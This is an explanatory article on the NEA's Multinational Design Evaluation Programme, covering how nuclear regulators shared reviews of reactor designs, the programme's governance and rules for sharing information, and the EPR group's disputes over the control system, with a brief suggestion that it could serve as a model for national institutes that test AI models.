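# The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme: joint review of new nuclear reactor designs, and whether it could be a pattern for testing frontier AI models

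## How a reactor design is reviewed, and why regulators began to share the work

The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) is a forum in which national nuclear regulators share their safety reviews of new reactor designs. Ten countries set it up in 2006, and the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a Paris-based body of the OECD, serves as its secretariat. Each participating regulator still decides whether to allow a reactor in its own country and how much weight to give to what it hears from the others. MDEP itself issues no licences. A similar arrangement may be useful for testing advanced AI models. Several governments now run institutes that do this, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Two institutes may well examine the same model with separate staff and methods, a kind of overlap that reactor regulators have been dealing with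 for two decades.

### Who does what in licensing

The vendor is the company that designs and sells the reactor, such as Westinghouse in the United States or Areva in France (Framatome ANP until 2006). The buyer, usually an electricity company, applies for permission to build and run the plant. Once it has permission, it is called the licensee and is responsible for the plant's safety, even though the vendor designed the reactor. The regulator is the national authority that grants or refuses permission, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the US, ASN in France, STUK in Finland, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in the UK, or the NNSA in China.

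The applicant must make a written case that the plant is safe, with a safety analysis at its core. The applicant's engineers postulate a set of accidents, such as a break in a large coolant pipe or the loss of all outside electricity. For each one, they calculate how hot the fuel would get, how high the pressure would climb, and how much radioactive material could escape. They compare the results with the limits in the regulations and check their computer codes against experiments.

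The regulator's specialists then read the analysis, often rerun parts of it with their own computer codes, and send the applicant written questions. The applicant answers with more data, a new calculation or sometimes a change to the design. When the specialists have no more questions on a subject, they write down what they examined, what they accepted and why. In the US this document is called the safety evaluation report. A design review therefore produces a long written record of questions, answers and findings that another regulator could in principle read.

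Regulators license a nuclear plant in steps. In *SSG-12 Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists site evaluation, design, construction, commissioning, operation and decommissioning among the stages that licensing should cover, and advises that the steps be discrete and in a logical order. Many countries grant one licence to build a plant and another to operate it once the owner has finished and tested it. The NRC also offers a combined licence, which covers construction and, if the finished plant meets criteria fixed in advance, operation.

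All this is expensive. When Areva applied for US approval of its EPR reactor in December 2007, the design was already under construction in two European countries. Even so, preparing the 12,000-page application and adapting the design to American conditions cost $200 million and took about 325 engineers and 55 support staff, according to World Nuclear News' *Areva puts USEPR before regulators*.

### Approving a design before anyone has chosen a site

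Most of a regulator's questions about a reactor, such as how strong the pressure vessel is, have the same answer wherever the plant is built. Some countries therefore let a vendor submit a design for review before there is a particular project, and leave earthquakes, floods and emergency plans for the site review.

In the US, the NRC can certify a reactor design as safe, independently of any site or plan to build, by issuing a regulation. A company that later applies to build the reactor refers to the certified design, and the questions settled by the certification are not reopened. NRC staff first carry out the technical safety review, which ends in a final design approval, and the rulemaking follows. *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants*, a rule the NRC proposed in 2006, covers design certification along with the early site permit, the standard design approval,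 the combined licence and the manufacturing licence. An applicant can choose among these and combine them.

The British equivalent is the Generic Design Assessment (GDA), which ONR and the Environment Agency run together. The applicant is called a "requesting party" because it may consist of several companies, as the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations* (2025) explains. If the assessment succeeds, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation and the Environment Agency issues a Statement of Design Acceptability. Neither is a licence, and anyone who wants to build the reactor must still apply for a specific site. The regulators can also issue interim versions of both documents. The Construction Index's *Interim approval for nuclear designs* (2011) reports that the EPR received them in December 2011, with full approval depending on how EDF and Areva applied the lessons of the Fukushima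 accident. In 2019 the two regulators made the process more flexible, so that it could assess small modular reactors and less mature designs and lead to outcomes other than approval or rejection.

Both routes save work inside one country. In 2006 the NRC went further and asked companies planning to build the same design to standardise their licence applications. But a US certification has no legal force in Britain or Finland. A vendor with customers in four countries faced four reviews of largely the same reactor, and four sets of specialists had to learn the design.

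### The EPR and the AP1000

Two designs dominated MDEP's early years. Both are pressurised water reactors, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, but they take quite different approaches to safety.

The EPR is a very large reactor of French and German design, with a gross output of about 1,770 megawatts. It has four independent emergency cooling systems, any one of which can remove the heat that the core still gives off after shutdown. If all four fail and the core melts through its vessel, a structure below called the core catcher holds and cools the molten material. A two-layer concrete wall 2.6 metres thick surrounds the building and should withstand both an aircraft impact and pressure from inside. These figures come from doc.surf's *EPR nuclear reactor*, an encyclopaedia-style summary and so a weaker source than a regulator's file. It also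 gives the design's maximum frequency of core damage as 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ per station per year, or roughly once in two million years, a calculated figure that nobody could check by observation.

Westinghouse's AP1000 is smaller, at roughly 1,100 megawatts. The EPR has extra pumps and diesel generators to power them, while the AP1000 is designed to do without them in an emergency. Water in tanks above the core flows down by gravity. Heat passes out through a steel containment shell, and water from a tank on top of the building runs down the outside of the shell and evaporates. The reactor is meant to stay cool for 72 hours with no operator action and no power from outside or from diesels. These systems, which engineers call passive, need far fewer working machines, but a few valves still have to open when needed, and the regulator has to trust calculations of slow natural flows, which are harder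 to test than a pump. When the MDEP group on the AP1000 first met in February 2009, one of the three subjects it chose to begin with was squib valves, which are opened by a small explosive charge, according to the NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme 2008 Annual Report* (2009).

Regulators also differed in which design they knew best. The NRC had certified the AP1000 in 2005, well before there was any firm plan to build one. The EPR was already under construction at Olkiluoto in Finland, and European regulators had studied it most closely.

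### Diaz's proposal

On 8 February 2005 Framatome ANP asked the NRC to begin a pre-application review of the EPR. The company had first intended to offer a different reactor in the United States, but changed its mind largely because of the EPR project in Finland. One of its managers told *Nuclear Engineering International*, in *Introducing the US EPR*, that a plant under construction gave them a complete design, "not just on paper". The company used the Finnish design information in its American application, and at a meeting in February 2006 it told NRC staff that it was converting material from Olkiluoto to US codes (NRC, *Summary of February 23, 2006, Meeting with Framatome ANP*, 2006).

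The vendor was reusing its work, but the regulators were not reusing theirs in any organised way. Nils Diaz, the NRC's chairman, proposed to change this with a "Multinational Design Approval Program", which he set out in a white paper of 24 May 2005. On 22 July he asked his fellow commissioners to start its first stage. Diaz (2005), in *Multinational Design Approval Program (MDAP), Stage 1*, pointed out that French, German and Finnish authorities had been reviewing the EPR for several years and knew its safety issues well. NRC staff had already held discussions and shared research with foreign regulators in earlier reviews, and he wanted to make this a formal practice.

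In Stage 1, the NRC would run its ordinary design certification review of the EPR, with ASN and STUK contributing expertise as "expert consultants, similar to NRC contractors". The Canadian regulator would do the same for the ACR, a reactor of Canadian origin. NRC staff would treat the foreign regulators' technical input like a contractor's and would remain responsible for every decision. Diaz estimated that this would take two extra staff-years in fiscal 2006 and thought it "likely" that efficiencies would produce a net saving in later years, but he gave no calculation for the saving. By late 2007 the NRC had budgeted 2.7 staff-years for the programme in 2008 and requested 3.9 for 2009. These figures don't measure what the programme may have saved in the reviews themselves.

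The comparison with contractors bothered Diaz's colleagues. Commissioner Merrifield voted yes, but in his comments on Diaz's *Multinational Design Approval Program (MDAP), Stage 1* (2005) he noted that the NRC can ignore a contractor's poor work or cancel the contract, and cannot easily do either to the French government. Diplomacy, he wrote, would oblige the agency to review all foreign work in the same way, and how much it relied on that work should stay confidential as far as possible. This is a difficulty for any scheme in which one authority uses another's assessment, because the authority must be free to find the assessment inadequate, but saying so publicly would damage the cooperation that produced it. Merrifield's answer protects the relationship but makes the process less open. Gregory Jaczko, another commissioner, shared the worry and approved Stage 1 only "as a trial effort" under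 the agreements the NRC already had with other countries.

The Commission approved Stage 1 on 8 September 2005 and wrote most of these reservations into its orders. The orders, which Vietti-Cook (2005) passed on to the staff in *COMNJD-05-0006*, required the working arrangements to rest on existing bilateral agreements, gave the State and Energy departments a chance to comment, and required NRC staff to evaluate foreign input in detail before using it in a review. That last condition limits how much work sharing reviews can save. An agency that must check another regulator's work thoroughly still has to study the subject itself, though it gains a second opinion and perhaps better access to test data, which Merrifield hoped for.

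Diaz outlined the more ambitious later stages in a set of slides that same September, *Multinational Design Approval Program for New Nuclear Power Plants*. In Stage 2, which would begin after about a year, the countries would converge on acceptable engineering codes, quality assurance requirements and which safety research counts as good evidence. They would also practise reciprocity in overseeing the factories that make reactor components. Stage 3 was for Generation IV reactors, advanced designs then still being researched. Fully approved designs, with "multinational acceptance", would enter a global marketplace for the nations that signed up.

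Diaz also said that siting, environmental assessment, legal questions, and the inspection and testing of the actual construction would stay national. His list left out the design review, which by his own account was the largest and hardest part of the safety work. National regulators would keep "all licensing and regulatory decisions", but one that had helped to approve a design jointly would find it awkward to refuse the same design at home. The benchmark for the quality of joint reviews was to be "comparable to, or better than, U.S. standards". Other regulators could reasonably have read the plan as an American certification process that they were invited to join.

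### From approval to evaluation

Accounts of the founding differ slightly in whom they credit. The NEA's newsletter of December 2006 traces the idea to Diaz in July 2005. The NEA's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Phase 1 Summary Report 2006-2021* traces it to cooperation among the NRC, ASN and STUK on the EPR, which France and Finland had been working on together before the Americans joined. André-Claude Lacoste, who headed ASN, recalled "frank and open discussions" between the NRC and European regulators, according to the NEA's *MDEP 4th Conference Proceedings* (2017). These accounts are probably all true, with Diaz supplying the plan and the name for a programme that built on the Europeans' habit of cooperating.

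The programme was first called the Multinational Design Approval Programme. The NEA (2006) still used "Approval" in the first 2006 issue of its newsletter, as did NRC staff in a paper of 1 September. By 9 November, when the NEA (2006) announced in a press release that it would support the new stage, "Evaluation" had replaced "Approval". Its December newsletter mentions the old name but does not explain the change. The most likely reason is that "Approval" implied a joint decision, which no government had offered to accept. The texts of autumn 2006 state that participants retain their sovereign authority "at all times". Lacoste, looking back in 2017, gave the "A" in the old acronym as "Assessment".

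The programme's aims had changed along with its title, and no longer included multinational acceptance of approved designs. Representatives of the ten countries and the IAEA held a planning meeting in June 2006. In September the heads of the regulators adopted terms of reference in Paris, elected Lacoste to chair their Policy Group and gave the NRC the chair of the technical committee beneath it. They kept Diaz's three stages but changed what each involved. According to the December newsletter (NEA, 2006), Stage 1 was cooperation within existing rules, Stage 2 was convergence of codes, standards and safety goals, and Stage 3 would apply the results to future reactors. Practices were to converge "if reasonably practicable".

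Diaz had pictured Europeans helping with an American review in Stage 1, but the American application would not arrive until the end of 2007, while the Finns had a plant to license. The NRC therefore helped STUK instead. In a March 2007 letter to Lacoste, the NRC (2007) described how STUK had passed on documents about the main control room at Olkiluoto, which its applicant, the Finnish utility TVO, had submitted. NRC staff read them and sent back questions for STUK to consider. STUK was expected to do the same when the US application came in. Probabilistic risk assessment (the estimation of how likely various accidents are) and fire protection were further candidates for this treatment. The arrangement was more modest than placing consultants inside another regulator's review, and it avoided Merrifield's problem because questions from abroad do not bind the regulator that receives them.

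Stage 2 started with a one-year pilot project. Its working groups compared how the ten countries regulated severe accidents, emergency core cooling and digital control systems, and how they oversaw component factories. Before the pilot had reported, Jaczko tried to stop it from going further. Jaczko (2007), in *Multinational Design Evaluation Program (MDEP) Stage 2 Conclusions and Recommendations*, called the NRC's rules "an inherently sovereign responsibility" that should not depend on other countries' practices. He argued that international codes would be very hard to write, would raise problems of liability and intellectual property, and would add little if anything to safety. He also feared that a country new to nuclear power and short of money would be tempted to adopt a ready-made MDEP review and never build a competent safety agency of its own. He thought a safety regulator should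 not be concerned with making reactors cheaper to sell.

Dale Klein, who had succeeded Diaz as chairman, found this last suggestion "astonishing" and replied that safety had been the primary objective from the start. Commissioner Peter Lyons agreed with Jaczko that the NRC should not promote nuclear power, but did not think that this was MDEP's purpose. Lyons wrote that countries had long shared standards and guides, and that regulators had good reason to look at components together because they now came from factories all over the world. Both voted against Jaczko. The Commission still told its staff that it would want specific proposals, expected benefits and costs before authorising anything beyond the pilot, a condition Lyons had included in his vote.

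Jaczko's fear for newcomers hardly applied to the programme at the time, because membership was meant for mature, experienced regulators expecting new reactors. (The United Arab Emirates and Türkiye joined only in 2012 and 2013.) He was closer to the truth about the difficulty of common codes. A few weeks after the vote, the technical committee concluded that harmonising requirements was not feasible in the short term, meaning for any of the designs then under review. Reyes (2007), the NRC's senior staff official, reported this to the Commission in *Multinational Design Evaluation Program* and still recommended staying in the programme. The committee thought that cooperation had to come before convergence, because regulators cannot align their processes until they understand each other's. It proposed replacing the three stages with a single programme, with one working group for each reactor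 design that several countries were reviewing and others for subjects common to all designs. The Policy Group approved that structure, with a list of ten tasks, in March 2008. It gave the programme two years, and a year later extended this to at least five.

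## Members, committees and the rules for sharing documents

The structure that MDEP's Policy Group approved in March 2008 lasted, with few changes, until the end of 2021. In that time the programme grew from ten regulators to sixteen, and from two reactor designs to six. As it grew, its members had more need for rules about who could join and who could read whose documents.

### Who could join

The ten founders were the regulators of Canada, China, Finland, France, Japan, Korea, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2012, Sweden and Türkiye in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Argentina in 2017, according to the NEA's summary of the years to 2021. Sweden withdrew in 2019.

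Seats on the Policy Group and the technical committee were for "mature, experienced" authorities, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme 2009 Annual Report* (2010), and their countries had to have committed to building new reactors or have firm plans to do so soon. This is probably because a regulator reviewing an application has its own questions and findings to share, while one without an application can only read what others have written. The condition also kept the number of readers small, which mattered to vendors.

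The programme held its first conference in Paris in September 2009, and about 170 people from 23 countries attended. Some regulators from countries with small nuclear programmes and several industry representatives asked for some form of international approval of reactor designs, much as Diaz had once imagined. Every MDEP regulator present, and some of the other regulators from countries with small programmes, answered that countries needed strong regulators of their own, helped by cooperation.

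The Policy Group never offered joint approval, but in January 2011 it created two lower levels of membership so that more countries could take part. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme 2010 Annual Report* (2011) describes both. An associate member was a regulator that had never licensed a reactor but whose country had firmly committed to reviewing a design in the near term. It needed an agreement with the vendor on proprietary information (material the vendor keeps secret for commercial reasons), had to be ready to contribute, and could join only the work on particular designs. A candidate was an experienced regulator whose country planned new reactors in the medium or long term, and which could benefit from the work on general subjects in the meantime.

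The United Arab Emirates and Türkiye both entered as associates, according to *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme*, a set of slides from the NEA secretariat (Husse, 2015). Jaczko had feared that newcomers of this sort would never build a competent agency. The Emirati regulator seems to have done so, judging by its role in MDEP. By 2021 it was leading the working group on the APR1400, the Korean reactor that it had licensed at Barakah. But the UAE is rich, and Jaczko was worried about poor countries. By 2016 the entry condition no longer included the words "mature, experienced" and required only the commitment to build.

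### Committees and working groups

The Policy Group, made up of the heads of the regulators, set the general direction and decided who could take part. Petteri Tiippana, the director-general of STUK, became its chair in January 2015. The Steering Technical Committee, which sat below the Policy Group, had one senior staff member from each regulator and one from the IAEA. It chose the topics, set up working groups, approved their papers and wrote the procedures for handling shared information. Every working group had a lead country, a deputy and a programme plan with activities and a schedule. Finland chaired the EPR group because it was building the reactor, and France was deputy because the design came from there.

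Most of the technical work took place in the design-specific working groups. Three regulators could form one if they were reviewing the same reactor, preparing to review it or overseeing its construction. A member whose government or electricity companies were only exploring a design could attend as an observer, as long as the group controlled the observer's access to proprietary information. Observer status was meant to last only until the country's plans and the necessary agreements allowed full participation. Within a group, specialists met in technical expert subgroups on subjects such as severe accidents. A regulator could also bring its technical support organisation, an outside body that does safety analysis for it.

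| Reactor design | Start of the group | Regulators that took part |
|---|---|---|
| EPR (French and German) | January 2006, with Finland, France and the US | Canada, China, Finland, France, India, Sweden, UK, US |
| AP1000 (US) | November 2008 | Canada, China, India, Sweden for a time, UK, US |
| APR1400 (Korean) | August 2012 | Finland for a time, Korea, UAE, US |
| VVER (Russian) | 2013 | China, Finland, Hungary, India, Russia, Türkiye |
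| ABWR (a boiling water reactor, from US and Japanese vendors) | 2013 or January 2014 (the NEA gives both) | Finland for a time, Japan, Sweden, UK, US |
| HPR1000 (Chinese) | September 2017 | Argentina, China, South Africa, UK |

As the table shows, joining the programme didn't automatically make a country a member of a design group. In 2009 four of the ten founders, Japan, Korea, Russia and South Africa, belonged to neither of the two existing groups because they weren't reviewing an EPR or an AP1000. South Africa didn't join a group until 2017. A country's membership of a group could also end when its plans changed. Finland left the APR1400 and ABWR groups after it cancelled the Olkiluoto 4 project in 2015. Canada had put its EPR review on hold by 2011, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Annual Report April 2015-April 2016* (2016) no longer lists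 it as a member of the EPR group.

Regulators without a design to discuss could still take part in the three issue-specific groups, which MDEP set up in 2008 and opened to all members and the IAEA. The first compared the engineering codes for pressure vessels, pipes, pumps and valves. The second dealt with digital instrumentation and control, the computer systems that monitor a reactor and trigger its safety equipment. The third coordinated inspections of the factories that make reactor components. MDEP chose these subjects because they mattered for safety in every member country and because the regulators handled them differently.

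In June 2015, after collecting data from members on the programme's value to them, the Policy Group extended MDEP to 2022 but decided to focus it on reactor designs. The issue-specific groups were to close or move elsewhere, mainly to the NEA's Committee on Nuclear Regulatory Activities, where more countries could benefit from them. The groups on codes and on digital systems moved in 2017 and 2018, along with the ABWR group, and the factory inspection group ended its work under MDEP in 2021.

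The NEA served as secretariat and had no vote on any of this. It ran the library and the public website and organised the conferences. Its staff also served the Committee on Nuclear Regulatory Activities and the Generation IV International Forum, which deals with more advanced reactors, so they could warn one body when it was about to repeat another's work. The IAEA sat on the Steering Technical Committee, attended Policy Group meetings and joined the issue-specific groups. It also received the common positions on general subjects to consider for its own safety standards. It was not a member of the design-specific groups, where regulators discussed open licensing cases and vendors' confidential documents.

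### How a document moved from one regulator to another

A vendor gives its national regulator material that it would never show a competitor, and national law obliges the regulator to protect it. Two regulators who want to exchange such material normally sign a bilateral agreement, which works well for a pair like France and Finland. But ten regulators make 45 pairs and sixteen make 120, and not every pair had signed an agreement, so MDEP needed common rules as well.

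These rules were spread over several texts. Husse lists general terms of reference, covering sovereignty, membership and the formation of working groups, and specific ones, covering proprietary information and the library. There were also a communication protocol and a set of internal procedures. A transition team reworked the terms of reference at the end of the period. The resulting document, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme Terms of Reference* (2022), gives the most detail on the duties of sender and receiver. Its wording can't be assumed to apply to the earlier years, but its main principle was already in force in 2009. All the others had to protect whatever the originator of a document claimed was proprietary or sensitive.

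In 2009, STUK gave the EPR group a letter it had sent Areva about what was wrong with the reactor's instrumentation and control system. Documents like this usually went through a contact person, whom each regulator appointed to choose material for the MDEP library and deal with the NEA's librarian. Each document had to be in English or come with an English abstract. The NEA then put it on a password-protected website, which had one level of access for all members and another only for those in design-specific groups. By 2016 each design group had its own restricted area, so Japan's regulator could not read a letter filed in the EPR area, although Japan was a founding member. Individuals got access at the request of their country's representative on the Steering Technical Committee, and were generally members of that committee or of the working groups.

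If the letter quoted Areva's design data, STUK could claim that part as proprietary. Under the 2022 terms, the regulator disclosing the information must label it explicitly. The label can cover trade secrets that may have economic value and that their owner has kept confidential. It has no effect on information that is already public, or that the receiver already had without restrictions, lawfully got from someone else, or worked out independently. The receiving regulator may show labelled material only to people on its staff or at its technical support organisation who need it for their work. Sharing it with anyone else requires the consent of the regulator that supplied it.

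The receiver may also use the material only for MDEP's programme of work. That work is largely to help national reviews, so the members presumably read the clause as allowing the NRC, for example, to rely on a Finnish document in an American licensing decision. A strict reading would forbid this and defeat the purpose of sending the document. A regulator that wanted to quote the document in a published safety evaluation would still have to ask first.

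National law can override these rules. Many countries have freedom of information laws, and a court or a statute may force a regulator to publish what it holds. The regulator must then tell the sender before it releases anything, and the terms encourage it to use whatever protection its own law offers. A regulator that knows it can't keep the restrictions must tell the sender, who then decides whether to share the document. The duties continue after a member leaves or the programme ends. The terms contain no penalty for a breach and no procedure for settling disputes. In practice, the sender's protection is probably that other members would share less with a careless regulator in future.

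The communication protocol dealt with public statements. In 2009 members of a design group agreed to show one another MDEP's positions on a subject before making them public. The rule in the 2015–16 annual report is broader and covers any new information related to new reactors. The NEA gives no reason for the protocol, but it was probably adopted because several countries were building the same reactor at the same time. If one regulator announced a fault in it, journalists and politicians would immediately ask the others what they knew.

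In 2009 the Steering Technical Committee intended to consider opening parts of MDEP's library to all NEA countries, and perhaps some to the public, but in 2021 access was still limited to regulators that were or had been members. At its last meeting, on 14 December 2021, the Policy Group decided how to handle requests from countries outside the programme. The NEA's staff may decide for themselves whether to share a document without proprietary content. If the document is proprietary, they must either ask the country it came from for permission or send the applicant there, so that country still decides whether to share it. The staff also report every such request to the Committee on Nuclear Regulatory Activities.

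### What regulators sent each other

Much of what the regulators exchanged consisted of questions. When NRC staff sent an applicant a request for additional information, the other regulators reviewing the same design could read it and decide whether to ask their own applicant the same thing. Sharing work this way takes little effort. A question shows where another specialist had doubts and usually reveals little of the vendor's design. The exchange over the Olkiluoto control room in 2007 worked the same way. Both the annual reports and the NEA's final summary single out the sharing of questions as a clear benefit to the design groups and credit it with better-informed and more harmonised decisions. This is the programme's own assessment, and neither the reports nor the summary gives the number of questions shared or of answers that changed a review.

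Regulators also shared draft safety evaluations and findings, so that colleagues abroad could learn of a conclusion before it was official. The most valuable documents for a reviewer were perhaps regulators' own recalculations of a vendor's accident analysis. These take specialists a long time, and a second regulator can compare them with its own calculations or decide that it doesn't need to repeat the work. The NEA observed that "the majority" of regulators were content to share their recalculations, which implies that some were not.

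The library had two tools for smaller matters. The group on digital systems had a "Quick Inquiry" procedure that let a member put a formal question to the others and stored the answers in a searchable database. The EPR group kept a list of open technical issues, with a summary of each, its status in every country and links to the documents. Members also talked outside these channels. After a few meetings, specialists knew whom to call in other countries. Several regulators hosted meetings near a construction site, where the group could see the parts of the plant it had been arguing about and question the licensee.

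### What got in the way

The largest obstacle to taking part was competing work, not secrecy. The NEA described "other regulatory work of higher priority" as "by far the biggest impediment", and the Covid-19 pandemic made it worse. This is to be expected in a voluntary programme, since regulators have legal duties and deadlines at home, and nobody refuses or delays a licence because a specialist missed a meeting in Paris. Members also had to read old minutes and agree on a view within their own agency before each meeting, and those who contributed little gained little from the programme.

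Member countries shared information under different legal terms, so a document that one regulator could send freely might need permission in another country. Because of export controls on nuclear technology, some technical material needed a licence before it could go to a foreign regulator, even one in the same working group. Commercial interests could also prevent sharing, as specialists in the EPR group found with proprietary risk studies.

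Vendors and licensees had their own reasons to be uneasy, because people in many countries could read a document in the library, and some of those countries had competing reactor industries. The NEA answered that only participating regulators had access, and it urged members to make sure the companies understood this. Otherwise, regulators and the groups of owners and operators might hesitate to provide sensitive documents. The restriction might not reassure a vendor who doubted that a foreign regulator would keep secrets from its own country's industry.

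Members used English as their common language at meetings, which put some of them at a disadvantage. When someone didn't follow a point, the group stopped and went through it in detail until everyone had understood it and been able to ask questions. This was slow, but perhaps worthwhile for subjects such as emergency cooling. Much also depended on the chair, who had to know the reactor well enough to follow the fine points. The NEA found the chairs "variable" in experience and effectiveness. It suggested written guidance for chairs and an introductory note for newcomers, both of which the programme had apparently lacked for fifteen years.

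### Vendors in the meetings, and the industry's own group

The working groups invited companies to selected parts of their meetings because a vendor knows all the versions of its reactor and why they differ, while a regulator knows in detail only the version proposed for its own country. In 2009 Areva explained to the EPR group how the designs for Britain, the United States, France and Finland differed. The AP1000 group met Westinghouse and its customers, and the VVER group invited the Russian state company Rosatom and the institutes that had designed the plants. The ABWR group used information from the vendors to draw up a table comparing the features of eight existing and proposed versions of that reactor, which it would otherwise have had to piece together from separate national files.

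The NEA concluded that having a company present could stifle discussion between regulators and become counter-productive, but it also called company participation crucial for dealing with specific issues. It didn't explain how the stifling happened, but two reasons seem likely. A specialist who has not yet reached a finding will be reluctant to raise tentative doubts in front of the company whose application is under review. If she says she is satisfied, the company can use that as an argument with a stricter regulator. Inviting companies to only part of a meeting was a sensible compromise, since the regulators could hear the company's explanation and then discuss among themselves whether they believed it.

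In January 2007 the World Nuclear Association, which represents the nuclear industry, also set up a working group to deal with MDEP as a whole, called Cooperation in Reactor Design Evaluation and Licensing (CORDEL). Nuclear Engineering International reported that its mission was to promote standardised reactor designs, and it sought a dialogue with regulators on common safety standards. According to *Plant Performance Working Groups*, this would mean in practice that other countries accept a design certification issued by one recognised authority. MDEP could not offer this, because its members had agreed from the start that each would decide for itself.

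CORDEL kept pressing and presented a proposal for harmonising regulations at the 2009 conference. According to slides by the World Nuclear Association, senior executives of twelve companies, including Areva, EDF, Westinghouse and Toshiba, published a letter supporting CORDEL in April 2010, addressed to Lacoste and the heads of the IAEA and the NEA. Members of the Policy Group met CORDEL in the following months. Both sides saw some benefit in working together on engineering codes and on safety classification, the ranking of equipment by its importance to safety. These subjects were much narrower than mutual acceptance of certificates, and a regulator could cooperate on them without giving up any decision.

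In February 2015 CORDEL sent the Policy Group a paper on MDEP's future, the World Nuclear Association's *CORDEL View of the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP)*, which called the programme "a valuable counterpart". CORDEL wanted, among other things, a process by which regulators would formally approve codes and standards, and more sharing of insights with regulators outside the programme. It also asked how designs could stay standardised throughout a plant's life. The Policy Group discussed the paper on 4 June and agreed that contact with industry was useful and should continue. At the same meeting it decided to close or transfer the issue-specific groups, including the two whose meetings CORDEL had attended. MDEP replied to seven of CORDEL's proposals in August. Contact continued for a while at least. At the programme's 2017 conference, according to the NEA, the World Nuclear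 Association's director general, Agneta Rising, described close cooperation at every level from the Policy Group down to the expert groups, and again called for harmonised requirements and standardised designs.

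## The EPR: several regulators examine one design

The regulators in the EPR group began their reviews thinking they were all looking at the same reactor. Comparing notes, they found that Finland, France, Britain and China were getting different control systems, according to MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020). The differences came partly from national rules and partly from customers' wishes and the choices of the company that designed the system. The group therefore couldn't divide one review among its members. It had to work out how the versions differed, and whether a conclusion about the Finnish plant also held for the French one.

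### The group and its specialists

The Finnish, French and American regulators began comparing their reviews in 2006, and the group held its first formal meeting in January 2008. Eight regulators belonged to it at some point, but never more than seven at once, because Canada left in 2012 and Sweden joined in 2013. The Americans left in 2016 after their review was suspended. This history comes from MDEP's *EPR Working Group Closure Report* (2021).

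Most of the detailed work fell to technical expert subgroups. The first meeting agreed on six, of which three soon merged, and the group added another in 2016. This left five for most of the later years:

- The subgroup on accidents and transients (disturbances such as the loss of a pump) compared the rules that each country applied to the vendor's accident calculations. It also took up particular physical problems. The cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and holds back the chain reaction. After a small leak, water without boron can collect in the cooling circuit, and the reaction could pick up suddenly if that water reached the core. The regulators agreed a common position on this so that they would assess it consistently.
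- The severe accident subgroup dealt with accidents in which the core melts. It studied the core catcher and the EPR's unusual containment, which has an inner and an outer room so that staff can enter the outer one while the reactor is running. It also compared the computer codes that members used and found significant similarities and some differences.
- The subgroup on probabilistic safety assessment compared estimates of how likely a serious accident was. In an early exchange, STUK gave the NRC a summary of the EPR risk study. NRC staff drew up further questions for their own applicant and passed these on to STUK and ASN.
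- The commissioning subgroup, the one added in 2016, followed the start-up of new plants and sent observers to vibration tests at Taishan in China.
- The subgroup on digital instrumentation and control had the most contentious subject.

By 2021 the group and its subgroups had published seven common positions on the EPR and seven technical reports.

### Why the control system worried the regulators

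A reactor's instrumentation and control system includes the screens and buttons in the control room. One part of the system keeps the plant within its normal limits, and another protects the reactor if the plant goes outside them, for example by shutting the reactor down and starting emergency cooling.

The EPR used two computer platforms for this. Areva's Teleperm XS, which the company had developed specifically for nuclear safety, ran the main protection system. SPPA-T2000, from Siemens, ran the ordinary controls, but it also carried out some of the protective functions needed in an accident. Siemens had developed it according to good industrial practice and not specifically to nuclear requirements, although it had a good record in other industries, as IRSN (2011) noted. (IRSN was the French institute that did safety analysis for ASN.)

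The protection system may have to deal with a failure in the control system, so the two should not fail together. In the EPR, they exchanged a great deal of data. The British regulator, then the nuclear directorate of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and later ONR, set out its objections in a letter to EDF and Areva on 16 April 2009. EDF is the French electricity company that was building an EPR at Flamanville and wanted to build more in Britain. In HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009), the regulator objected that less important systems could send commands to more important ones, including signals that could permit, veto or reset protective actions. British practice was usually to let information flow only from the safety system to the others.

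HSE also disputed the reliability figures. EDF and Areva claimed that the main protection system would fail once in 100,000 demands (10⁻⁵) and the SPPA-T2000 platform behind it once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). HSE pointed out that nuclear standards and guidance limit such claims to 10⁻⁴ even for systems of the highest class, which SPPA-T2000 was not.

Together, the two figures implied that both systems would fail only once in a billion demands. The general formula is:

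P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

If the two systems are independent, the second term is 10⁻⁴ and the product is 10⁻⁹. But suppose, for illustration, that a fault in a data link disabled both systems once in a million demands. The chance of losing both would then be at least 10⁻⁶, a thousand times higher than claimed, however reliable each system was by itself. For comparison, HSE cited Sizewell B, a British plant where a system of simpler hardware backed up the computerised one. The claimed probability of losing both there was 10⁻⁷. The EPR's designers wanted to claim a probability a hundred times lower, for two computer systems originally developed by the same company.

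HSE thought that the figures would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". The companies could not easily replace them with more modest, believable ones, because their own sensitivity study showed that this would raise the estimated risk close to HSE's limits or beyond them.

The letter also shows how one regulator's review helped another. The Finnish version of the EPR had a hardware backup, and both the Finnish and the American versions had control-room displays of the highest safety class. The British version had neither. HSE argued that these examples suggested such systems were "reasonably practicable", which is how far British safety law expects companies to go in reducing risks. It sent a copy of the letter to ASN and intended to send it to the other members of the EPR group. This is better evidence of MDEP's usefulness than the praise in its annual reports, because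 HSE used the foreign designs as an argument in an ongoing review. Areva may have found this unwelcome, since a feature it had added for one regulator became a reason for the next one to ask for it.

### The joint statement of November 2009

STUK was the first to raise the matter. Its director-general, Jukka Laaksonen, wrote to Areva's chief executive of his "great concern" about the control and protection systems. The letter leaked, and The Independent reported that in it he said he had first raised the problem in the spring of 2008. Areva and World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* both date STUK's first queries to December 2008. ASN wrote to EDF on 15 October 2009 that the safety of the SPPA-T2000 platform was not proven.

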